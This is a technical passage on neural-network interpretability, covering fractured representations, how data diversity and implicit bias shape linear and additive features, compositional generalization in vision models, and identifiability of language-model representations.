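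Kumar and colleagues made the same comparison with pictures. Their evolved network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website that showed users 15 pictures at a time. Users picked the ones they liked, and the site mutated and recombined the networks behind them to make the next 15. Nobody set the skull as a target, and the networks started small and gained units and connections over the generations.

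Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs that pixel's color. Running it on every pixel gives the whole picture, and recording one hidden unit's activation at every pixel shows what that unit does. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its picture was practically identical to the evolved network's.

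In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers below the output represents the two sides as symmetric. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. Changing one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained networks mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers chose which of these series of pictures to display, trying to show both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set.

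They call what they found in the trained networks a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several disconnected mechanisms handle a single concept, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that conventional training toward a fixed objective tends to produce fractured representations, in large models as well as small ones. In their tests, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, as though it had separate procedures for different objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but its answers alone cannot show whether it had learned a single procedure or had separate procedures that covered more cases.

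The trained skull network might be organized along directions other than its individual units. To check this, Kumar and colleagues re-expressed each layer along its main directions of variation, which made the features look only slightly more organized. They also varied the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and the evolved skull still changed coherently while the trained one did not. Networks with only ReLU units were fractured too. Hidden organization therefore seems unlikely, although the researchers judged all of these pictures by eye. Fractured layers could still be consistent between runs, since gradient descent could arrive at nearly the same disorganized intermediate layers every time.

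It is less clear what made the evolved networks better. In a 2011 study cited by Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley gave the same kind of evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as fixed targets and got much more bloated networks than the originals. This suggests that having no target mattered more than using evolution. The order of discoveries may also have mattered, because the skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human users. Changing the weights of one resulting skull network altered the picture fairly smoothly, but its features did not correspond to anything as specific as a mouth or an eye opening.

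### How much variety is in one picture

The diversity hypothesis also predicts poor features for a network that learns a single picture. The skull's mouth has one width and its eyes are always open, so nothing in the data shows that the mouth could change independently of the eyes. No identifiability theorem could guarantee recovery of a factor that never varies. In this respect, the trained skull network resembles a CoinRun agent trained on one level.

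Kumar and colleagues argue that the picture is more than a single example, because each pixel is a separate input and the whole picture shows the network's behavior on every input. The picture does cover every position, but it contains no variation in mouths. The network's failure to represent symmetry is harder to explain by a lack of diversity. At the training resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, the picture contains 32,768 mirrored pairs of pixels, nearly all of which are consistent with symmetry, yet the trained network did not represent that symmetry in its hidden layers. A defender of the diversity hypothesis could answer that learning each half separately was good enough for one picture.

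The evolved network has readable features and draws only one picture, but it may not be a counterexample to the "only if" half of the hypothesis, because its ancestors drew many other pictures. At each generation, users chose among variations, which probably favored networks whose mutations changed the picture in sensible ways. This could be described as training on a long series of changing goals. The evolved network and the one trained by gradient descent therefore differ in both the search method and the variety of goals, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible for the readable features.

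### Different features from the same data

Other experiments avoid this problem by keeping the data fixed and using gradient descent throughout. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one picture at a time and varied the networks' wiring and depth. They then changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. A network's score was the share of its weights that passed this check.

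The main method removes units that nearly duplicate others in the same layer, then retrains what is left. It reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units had clearer and more symmetric patterns. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three test pictures, while this one always scored above zero and did better with stronger optimizers. The score also depended on depth, peaking at a different number of layers for each picture and falling quickly on either side.

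The score is a crude measure of readability, because a weight that barely affects the picture also passes. The theory has a larger problem. Do and colleagues argue that almost every accurate network is factored at the ideal width and depth, but by their own formula the share is at most 0.26% for a target with three parts. The experiments still show that architecture and optimizer can change a network's features with the same data.

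Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective. They trained a second network, called a unified factored organizer (UFO), alongside the main one. The organizer is an autoencoder that tries to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. The main network minimizes

task error + λ × the organizer's reconstruction error

In one version, the organizer compresses a unit's 65,536 activations across the whole picture into two numbers. Irregular patterns are hard to rebuild from two numbers, so the main network receives a penalty for producing them. The network cannot avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations, because the method rescales them first. The organizer learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, which is meant to keep it from adapting to the irregular ones.

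Networks that drew the Picbreeder butterfly could develop much more regular and symmetric units with an organizer than with ordinary training. Sheppard and colleagues judged the units by eye, and the results varied with the random seed. In the published examples, the networks with an organizer drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Still, these networks trained on a single picture, so low diversity does not by itself rule out fairly orderly features.

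They also trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. On this task, networks often solve the training problems early but the held-out ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the transformer took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on held-out problems. The best organizer reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with the organizer never reached 99%, and another version of the organizer succeeded in only one run of eight. Some organizers with fixed random weights also helped, so part of the benefit may come from compression alone. This experiment measured how soon the transformer generalized, which is at best indirect evidence that people could interpret its features.

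Sheppard and colleagues suggest that fracture may be worst for topics with little training data, because many more functions fit a small dataset. They expect organizers to be especially useful for these topics, but have not tested this. If they are right, ordinary training may produce well-organized features for topics that the data cover well, which would considerably weaken the case that optimization and architecture matter more than data.

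### Linear connections between layers

Two further explanations address the narrower question of why so many concepts in language models correspond to linear directions. The first is the architecture. A transformer carries information in a running vector, to which each layer adds its output. Attention copies information between text positions through a linear map, and another linear map scores the possible next tokens.

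Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that these maps make linear features necessary. Let *h*(*c*) be the vector for a context *c*, *W* one of the linear maps, and *f* a feature such as which country the text is about. They assume that some fixed set of weights φ recovers the feature in every context:

φᵀ*W* *h*(*c*) = *g*(*f*(*c*))

If we write *w* for *W*ᵀφ, the left side becomes *w* · *h*(*c*). Any two contexts about France must then have the same projection onto *w*. A phrase such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" therefore carries the France feature along the same direction as the word "France".

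The theorem's conclusion is very close to its assumption, because if one linear readout works in every context, there is already a single direction along which it works. The theorem doesn't establish which concepts a network will make readable in this way. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to features the network uses nonlinearly, for instance to set attention weights.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a transformer on division modulo 97 with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear readout. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a structure known from earlier studies of grokking, and the probe succeeded. A nonlinear readout therefore allows linear features but doesn't require them. The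 data and architecture were the same in every run, so the random seed must have made the difference.

Saurez and colleagues also used the vectors of class names to classify descriptions that didn't contain those names. The best attention head in LLaMA3-8B sorted animals into six classes with 84% accuracy, while the best head in GPT-2 Small reached 25%, where chance was 17%. The two models did about equally well at identifying languages. Both have the linear maps that the theorem requires, so the maps alone can't explain the difference for animals. GPT-2 Small is far smaller and was trained on different data, and either could be the reason.

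### The bias of gradient descent

When many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, the optimizer still favors some of them. Researchers call this preference an implicit bias because it comes from the objective and the algorithm, without any explicit penalty (*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, 2024). In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that this bias pushes models to represent concepts linearly, as directions.

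In their model, texts and tokens both reflect a set of yes-or-no concepts. The text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender open, so either "king" or "queen" can follow. Gender is linear if the difference between the output vectors for "king" and "queen" points the same way as the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

Let *v* be one of these differences, and let *w*₁ and *w*₀ be the vectors for contexts that settle the gender as male and as female. After a male context, "queen" should have a probability near zero. The model's probabilities never reach exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The simplified loss is

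*L* = exp(−*v* · *w*₁) + exp(*v* · *w*₀)

Suppose *w*₁ = (1, 0) and *w*₀ = (−1, 0). The loss becomes 2 exp(−*v*₁), where *v*₁ is the first coordinate of *v*, and the second coordinate has no effect. If the difference starts at (0, 1) for the royal pair and (0, −1) for the ordinary pair, the two differences point in opposite directions. Gradient descent increases only the first coordinate of each. Once that coordinate reaches 10, the differences are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are about 11 degrees apart, and the angle is still shrinking. The loss would be just as low at (10, 50), but gradient descent doesn't reach that point from either start.

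Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. The pattern was weaker in LLaMA-2, an earlier Meta model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear features are not specific to any architecture, which conflicts with the view of Saurez and colleagues.

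Data still matters in their account. Unless they state otherwise, their proofs assume that every combination of concepts and every kind of context occurs in training. In one example with three concepts, training on a limited set of contexts made the direction for the second concept depend on the value of the first, and this dependence disappeared only with a larger set. In other simulations, linear structure remained even when some contexts or combinations were missing, so full coverage is not always necessary.

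### Raising diversity with everything else fixed

These accounts make different predictions about what happens when training data become more varied while the optimizer and architecture stay the same:

| Account | Prediction as diversity rises | Experiment to compare it with the diversity hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Fractured representations | Outputs improve, but the network still splits single concepts across several mechanisms | Train one network on more and more skulls, then vary its weights |
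| Linear connections | Concepts that the network reads out linearly stay linear; only the set of such concepts changes | Combine linear and nonlinear readouts with narrow and varied data |
| Implicit bias | Directions line up once contexts separate the concepts; further variety adds little | Vary the number of contexts and the length of training separately |

Kumar and colleagues proposed the skull experiment themselves, with two, four, eight or even trillions of skulls and an extra input that selects which one to draw. They think enough skulls might unify the network, or might only fracture it further while lowering the error. The diversity hypothesis suggests that if the mouths vary and the eyes do not, some weights should come to control the mouth, and none should make the skull wink. Training on the same number of unrelated pictures would help separate the effect of varying a skull's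 parts from the effect of having more pictures.

The closest existing result is unfavorable to diversity. When Do and colleagues fitted three targets with one network, its clean features disappeared. They attribute this to the targets needing different depths. But three targets are very few, and the experiment does not appear to have varied one part of a picture while keeping the rest fixed.

An experiment on readouts would need to probe for something other than the answer, such as hue in a network that reports shape, because a network that gives the right answers through a linear readout will always pass a linear probe for those answers. If hue became linearly readable in a network with a nonlinear readout, but only when the training data were varied, a linear readout could not be the explanation.

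Varying the length of training is a better test of implicit bias. In the "king" and "queen" example, longer training on the same contexts aligns the two differences, which the memorization argument behind the diversity hypothesis does not predict. If long training on a few contexts aligned the directions as well as short training on many, the result would support the optimization account, at least for linear structure. Nobody appears to have run any of these three experiments in full, although vision researchers have varied the training combinations while keeping the network fixed.

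## More data or more varied data: controlled experiments in vision

Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on images from a grid of two concepts, such as color and shape. They varied the number of images and the combination coverage separately, which Hilton's team could not do in CoinRun, and trained a new network for each pair of values.

### Filling in a grid

Each concept has *n* values, and each value appears in training with *k* values of the other concept, so coverage is *k*/*n*. With *k* = 2, the first color appears with the first and second shapes, the second color with the second and third, and so on, with the last color paired with the last and first shapes. Every color and every shape is equally common. Position, rotation and other properties also vary but have no labels. The network has one shared body and a linear readout for each concept. The test is whether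 it can classify both concepts correctly in combinations absent from training.

These conditions favor the network. The researchers even used the test combinations to decide which saved version of each network to keep, so the reported accuracies are inflated. Yet with three values per concept and six of the nine combinations in training, networks that were almost perfect on those six often failed on the other three. Accuracy at naming digits in colored images fell by around 78%. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one concept, as we would expect if the network learned the easier concept and used it to predict the other.

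To test quantity alone, Uselis and colleagues used three values per concept and one combination per value (*k* = 1), then increased the number of images up to fourfold. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% lower than on seen ones. This result is less informative than it looks because every color comes with exactly one shape, so a network that predicts shape from color alone gets every training label right. No number of extra images with the same pairings could resolve that ambiguity.

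An appendix has a fairer test, with photographs of real objects and two combinations per value. More images again failed to help, while more values or more combinations did. The colored digits also isolate the effect of coverage, because the training set stayed at 60,000 images while the share of combinations changed. With 40% of the combinations, the ResNet-50 classified 66.0% of the concepts correctly in unseen combinations, and with 80% it classified 95.1% correctly. A vision transformer improved from 71.0% to 94.5%. Coverage mattered far more than architecture here, but architecture made a larger difference on a harder set of irregular outlines. With 13 of 14 combinations per value in training, the ResNet-50 reached 80.1% on that set and the transformer only 66.0%.

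Percentage coverage doesn't fully explain accuracy on unseen combinations either. When Uselis and colleagues kept *k* fixed and increased *n*, accuracy tended to rise, although the share of combinations in training fell. Having many different colors and shapes seems to help in itself, perhaps because a general way of detecting color is more useful when a network has to name ten colors.

### From decodable to additive features

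The researchers also examined the networks' representations. They were looking for a linearly factored representation, in which the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector per concept value:

*f*(red square) = *u*(red) + *v*(square)

To estimate *u*(red), they averaged the representations of all red images, whatever the shape, and subtracted the average over all images. They then measured how well the sums reproduce the actual representations:

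*R*² = 1 − Σ‖*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*)‖² / Σ‖*f*(*x*) − *f̄*‖²

Here *f̄* is the average representation and *f̂*(*x*) is the reconstruction of image *x* from its concept vectors. A score of 1 means the representation is exactly additive.

Suppose a two-dimensional representation puts red circles at (0, 0), red squares at (0, 1) and blue circles at (1, 0). If the representation is additive, blue squares must be at (1, 1). Suppose they are at (0.4, 1) instead. A slanted line still separates red from blue in all four combinations, so a linear probe trained on all of them can classify color perfectly. But a classifier trained without blue squares would put its boundary at 0.5 on the first axis and classify them as red. Color is therefore decodable here, but the network does not represent it additively. The *R*² is still about 0.95, so a high score does not guarantee correct answers on new combinations.

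The second measure, orthogonality, is the average cosine between the vectors for one concept and those for the other. An average of 0 suggests that the two sets are perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence than *R*² because positive and negative cosines can cancel. For example, if each concept has two values and the vectors are measured from the overall average, the result is 0 whatever the angle between the two sets.

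As coverage increased, Uselis and colleagues saw the features change in three phases:

| Combinations in training | Probe trained on all combinations | Structure of the features | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | Below 80% | Spurious and entangled | Chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | Additivity begins to emerge | 60–80% |
| 75–100% | About 100% | *R*² above 0.8, average cosine below 0.1 | Above 90% on most datasets |

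The paper's summary defines the phases slightly differently. It starts the middle phase at 10%, describes the features in that phase as lacking linear structure, and puts the final cosine below 0.2. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose steadily with coverage, so the phases are probably rough divisions of a gradual change.

A linear probe would give interpretability researchers a misleading impression of the middle phase. If they probed such a network for color, they would get nearly perfect results and might conclude that it had learned a general color feature, but the network's own readout would still make mistakes on combinations missing from its training.

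### When 20 combinations are enough

Additive features make training data go much further. Suppose there are three colors and three shapes, and we have the average representations of red squares, red circles, green circles, green triangles, blue triangles and blue squares. We can work out where red triangles must be without seeing one:

*f*(red triangle) = *f*(red circle) − *f*(green circle) + *f*(green triangle)

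The circle and green terms cancel. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation is exactly additive, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that gets every unseen combination right. With ten colors and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

The proof treats each observed combination as an equation, such as *u*(red) + *v*(square) = the average for red squares. This gives 2*n* equations for 2*n* unknown vectors. The paper says that the system has full rank, which isn't quite right, since adding a vector to every color and subtracting it from every shape leaves all the sums unchanged. But the paper separately proves that the vectors for each concept must sum to zero, which removes the remaining freedom.

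Uselis and colleagues also assume that the vectors are as independent as possible, spanning 2*n* − 1 dimensions (19 for the ten-by-ten grid). Otherwise, some mixture of shape vectors might look like a color. They acknowledge that the vectors can't be this independent when there are too many values for the size of the representation, and they expect a weaker assumption would be enough.

The arrangement of the combinations also matters. If red and green came only with squares and circles, and blue and yellow only with triangles and stars, each color would still appear with two shapes and each shape with two colors. But no combination would connect the two groups, so the equations could not determine where a red triangle belongs.

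The theorem does not cover how a network learns additive features. With such features, 20 combinations would be enough, but networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only after seeing more than about three quarters of the combinations, or about 75. By then, few combinations were left to generalize to.

### Whether most combinations are always necessary

Three quarters is probably not a general threshold. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary networks on families of artificial tasks, where each task combined a few modules from a larger pool. They gave the networks an input and a description of the task, and tested them on held-out combinations of modules. Larger networks and more data both improved generalization. The additional data consisted of more distinct tasks, which increased variety, so this result need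 not contradict Uselis and colleagues. As the number of possible tasks grew, the networks needed more training tasks but a smaller share of the total.

These experiments also support the point about arrangement, since generalization suffered when a module never appeared in training or when one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. Making a few modules especially common had little effect, but making a few very rare hurt generalization. Quantity therefore matters in that a network needs enough examples of each part. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports a related pattern in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions.

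The networks that generalized had linearly decodable features for the parts of a task, even when Redhardt and colleagues specified the task only through examples. A linear probe could not recover the parts from the examples (*R*² = −0.23) but could recover them from a hidden layer (*R*² = 0.90), so the networks had evidently inferred them. However, each input came with a full specification of the task, and finding objects in photographs may be harder.

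### What pretrained models have learned

Large vision models train on far more images than these small networks, but the gaps that Uselis and colleagues found in LAION-400M suggest that those images still cover combinations of concepts sparsely. Even a pair as ordinary as "tiny seat" occurs rarely or never. Some gaps are unsurprising, such as "liquid bed", and a caption can omit an adjective that fits the picture.

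Pretraining reduced the need for varied examples but did not remove it. The researchers tested four pretrained networks in the way the theorem suggests. Without training the networks further, they estimated concept vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify the remaining combinations. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept in every dataset, but no model came close to 100% on every concept in every dataset. CLIP did best on color, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, did best on shape, size and orientation. Probes also improved with coverage. On the irregular outlines, the accuracy of a linear probe on DINOv2 rose from 68% with a quarter of the combinations to 86% with 93% of them, and a nonlinear probe reached 95%.

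In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask the reverse question of whether a model that generalizes must have additive features. They consider linear classifiers on a fixed representation, each trained on a permitted selection of concept combinations. They require every such classifier to be correct on the remaining combinations, and all of them to give the same probabilities. For concepts with two values and standard training, they prove that the representation must then be additive, with perpendicular directions for different concepts. In the earlier example with blue squares at (0.4, 1), a classifier trained without blue squares puts the color boundary at 0.5, while one trained without blue circles puts it at 0.2, so the two give different probabilities.

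The proof depends heavily on the requirement of identical probabilities, which the researchers describe as an idealization. If blue squares were at (0.8, 1), the representation would not be additive, but both classifiers would still get every color right. Good generalization therefore doesn't strictly require additive features.

Across many versions of CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and DINO, additivity scores were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with higher scores were more accurate on unseen combinations. These scores can't be compared with the 0.8 in the earlier experiments, because the researchers first rescaled the representations so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the result. The models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so we can't conclude from the correlation that more varied data made any of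 them more additive. Concepts with a natural order, such as size, usually took up at most four dimensions, and often two or fewer. Ten sizes represented in two dimensions, for example, cannot meet the independence assumption of the 2025 theorem.

### More kinds of picture

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested variety in a more realistic setting. They trained CLIP models on mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches and other styles, keeping the total number of images comparable. They then tested whether the models could recognize sketches of objects they had seen only in other styles.

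| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other objects | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of other objects | 28.1% |
| The same, but the sketched objects were not possible answers in the test | 36.9% |
| Sketches of the test objects included | 44.3% |

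Adding styles helped considerably, even when the test style was not among them. Adding sketches of other objects did not help, and may have done slight harm. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to classify any sketch as one of the objects they had seen sketched in training. When those objects were not among the possible answers, the models could no longer make this mistake, and accuracy rose by almost nine points. So adding a little coverage can be worse than adding none if it introduces a new correlation.

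This study also used sparse autoencoders, trained on the models' image representations, to count how many of the most important features for an object were the same in different styles. Training on more styles raised the overlap by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 3 to 4 for sketches. The effect is modest, but it is some of the most direct evidence that variety changes what a vision model represents when the amount of data stays about the same.

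Rough doodles in a style called quickdraw were a clear exception. The models recognized about half of them if they had seen doodles of the same objects in training, but under 2% if they had not. Removing style names from the captions brought the final representations of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on objects not seen as doodles in training stayed near zero. Inside the network, doodles still relied on partly separate neurons. Representations can evidently align well in the last layer while earlier layers use separate mechanisms, which resembles the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues describe.

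*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares four networks with the same architecture but different training images, and measures how much the dimensions of their representations recur in other vision models. A network trained only on faces scored lowest, at 0.056, and one trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet scored highest, at 0.106. The face dataset was more than twice as large as ImageNet, so the amount of data doesn't explain this difference. But a network trained only on faces may have less in common with other models because of what faces look like, and the paper does not claim to isolate the effect of diversity.

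### Whether people can read the features

None of these experiments tested how well people could interpret the features. Studies that tested this have compared existing models, which differ in much more than the variety of their data. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. People were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. The CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned images, were no easier to interpret overall than networks trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, though their later layers were easier to interpret than their early ones.

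Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated it for two models but replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the image that resembled the weak examples. Measured against these baselines, the transformer was more interpretable than the ResNet, whereas the original scores had favored the ResNet.

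Their own study extracted features with sparse autoencoders and asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a vision transformer trained on labeled images scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored lower: CLIP 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. Results on the description task were similar. Features active in a small part of the image were easier for people, and DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, did much better than DINOv2.

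These results count against a simple version of the diversity hypothesis, in which large and varied datasets are enough to make features readable, because we would then expect the newer models to do better. They do not refute it, since the training objectives also differed and Colin and colleagues list training data among the factors they did not examine. Colin and colleagues also selected features that were important for classifying ImageNet photographs, which may favor a model trained on labels. With only six models, the correlations are uncertain.

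People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model on which they did worst at the clicking task, so studies that rely on subjective ratings, as the CoinRun study did, may mislead. DINOv2 also had the most reproducible features. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder, 84% of them reappeared, compared with 50% for CLIP, so consistency wasn't a good guide to whether people had understood a feature either.

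It remains unclear whether the additive features in the grid experiments are interpretable. *R*² and the cosines stay the same if we rotate the whole representation, so every unit could respond to a mixture of color and shape even with a perfect score. The concept vectors were easy to interpret, but only because the researchers had labeled the images and knew which ones to average.

The network was also trained with labels to predict both concepts through linear readouts, which probably encouraged it to organize its last layer around them. Position and rotation varied just as freely in many of the images, but they were not labeled, and *R*² counts any trace of them as error. Measuring whether such unlabeled properties also become additive as their coverage grows would show how much of the effect comes from varied images rather than from labels. Asking people to identify the resulting features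 without telling them the concepts would test interpretability directly.

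## What next-token prediction fixes in a language model's representation

Unlike the networks in the grid experiments, a language model receives no concept labels. It learns to predict the next token of its training text, yet linear probes can often recover human concepts from its representations, and separately trained models often represent texts in similar ways. One possible explanation is that internet text is so varied that only one representation can predict it well. The theorems closest to this idea rely on the "diversity condition", which mainly concerns the model's own vectors rather than the text.

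### One linear map for every text

Let *f*(*x*) be a language model's final representation of a text *x*, and *g*(*y*) its output vector for a possible next token *y*. The token's score, or logit, is *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*), and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′))

The sum runs over all tokens *y*′, so it cancels when we divide one token's probability by another's. For any two tokens *a* and *b*,

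log [*p*(*a* | *x*) / *p*(*b* | *x*)] = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* builds its main theorem on this cancellation. Suppose a second model, with *f*′ and *g*′, gives every token the same probability after every text. The log-ratios must then match too. If both representations have *M* dimensions, choose *M* pairs of tokens and write the differences between their output vectors as the columns of a matrix *L* for the first model and *L*′ for the second. The *M* equations become

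*L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*)

If both matrices are invertible, then *f*′(*x*) = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ*f*(*x*). The matrix (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ does not depend on the text, so a single linear map converts the first model's representation of every text into the second's.

Here is an example with two dimensions and three tokens:

| Token | Output vector in model 1 | Output vector in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
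| "red" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| "green" | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Suppose model 1 represents "The tomato is" as (2, 1). The log-odds are then 2 for "red" against "blue" and 1 for "green" against "blue", which gives probabilities of about 67% for "red", 24% for "green" and 9% for "blue". If model 2 makes the same prediction, its representation (*u*, *v*) must satisfy *u* + *v* = 2 and 2*v* = 1, so it has to be (1.5, 0.5). For any other text, (*f*₁, *f*₂) in model 1 becomes (*f*₁ − *f*₂/2, *f*₂/2) in model 2.

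The two models make identical predictions, but the first unit of model 1 tracks red against blue, while the first unit of model 2 tracks a mix of red against blue and green against blue. The theorem therefore establishes only statistical identifiability up to a linear map.

### How little the condition asks of the text

The diversity condition guarantees that some choice of tokens makes *L* and *L*′ invertible. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so it needs at least 769 different tokens, and almost any sizable text contains that many. The condition also depends on where training has put the output vectors. The 2020 paper argues that networks with random initial weights will satisfy it, because randomly drawn differences have no chance of all falling in a smaller subspace.

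Nelson and colleagues restate the condition as a requirement that the tokens' output vectors have variance in every direction when we draw tokens at their frequency in the data. They consider this an extremely mild demand on the data and conclude that it is "best regarded as a condition on the model". A toy corpus with three sentence openings, each followed by "red", "green" or "blue" in different proportions, could satisfy it in a two-dimensional model, but an encyclopedia would not if the model's output vectors all lay in one plane of a three-dimensional space. The sufficient variability condition, by contrast, does constrain the data.

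The linear map relates the two representations only on texts where the two models give the same probabilities. Models trained on English recipes may give the same probabilities for recipes but different ones for French poetry, and then no linear map needs to relate their representations of poetry. More varied training text would extend the range of inputs over which the representation is fixed, but the representation of recipes would still be fixed only up to a linear map.

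In the 2020 paper's experiments, researchers used varying amounts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to train pairs of small networks to match a patch from the top of an image with one from the bottom. They then looked for the linear maps that made the two networks' representations correlate most strongly. The correlation rose with the number of training images and with the size of the hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. Larger samples of CIFAR-10 also contain more distinct photographs, so the experiments don't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

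They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than any of three earlier layers, as the theorem would suggest. But these models have representations of different sizes, a case the 2020 theorem does not cover.

### Properties that all equivalent models share

*All or None* drops the diversity condition and the requirement of equal size. Parts of a representation and of the output vectors may then have no effect on any prediction, as in the paper's three-token counterexample. The paper proves that two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts that do affect predictions correspond through suitable invertible linear maps. Those parts must have the same number of dimensions in both models, so a model with 1,600 dimensions can match the predictions of one with 768 only if no more than 768 of its dimensions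 affect its predictions. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

The paper then asks which linear properties the two models must share. Suppose we add a question *q*, such as "Is the text written in English?", to the end of a text *s*. The model represents the question linearly if

*f*(*s* + *q*) = *A f*(*s*) + *a*

for some matrix *A* and vector *a* that work for every text. If a second model has *f*′ = *Bf* with *B* invertible, then

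*f*′(*s* + *q*) = *B*(*A f*(*s*) + *a*) = (*BAB*⁻¹)*f*′(*s*) + *Ba*

The relationship is therefore linear in the second model too. The "all or none" in the title means that either every model with these predictions represents the question linearly or none does. When the diversity condition fails, the result holds only for properties within the parts that affect predictions.

Linear probes carry over in the same way, because *w* · *f*(*x*) = (*B*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* · *f*′(*x*). Angles can change, as in the table above, where the vectors for "red" and "green" are perpendicular in model 1 and 45 degrees apart in model 2. A model's predictions therefore cannot guarantee the perpendicular concept directions that Uselis and colleagues looked for in vision models.

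The training text helps determine which linear properties hold. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". *All or None* proves that this happens, within the part of the representation that affects predictions, exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. Parallel directions thus reflect a regularity in the predicted text. The theorem would also apply to four meaningless strings, so it gives no reason to expect that people will recognize the shared properties.

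Researchers often see parallel directions even in plots of whole representations, including the parts that the theorem allows to differ freely. *All or None* takes this as a sign that something outside the theorem causes the parallelism. The chosen number of dimensions may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or the architecture or training algorithm may favor simpler solutions, as work on implicit bias would suggest.

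### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues asked in 2025 whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly equivalent representations, and proved that they need not if we measure closeness by the KL divergence. A simplified version of their construction uses four tokens whose output vectors point in four directions:

| Token | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 |
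|---|---|---|
| "red" | Up | Up |
| "green" | Right | Down |
| "blue" | Down | Right |
| "yellow" | Left | Left |

In this example, every output vector has length 10, and there are four kinds of text, each with one correct next token. The representation of a text has length 1 and points toward the output vector of its correct token. Both models give the correct token a probability of about 99.99%. They differ only in which wrong token is least likely, so a token that has a probability of about 0.0045% in one model can have about 0.0000002% in the other. The KL divergence between the models is about 0.0005, and doubling the length of the output vectors reduces it to about 0.00000004.

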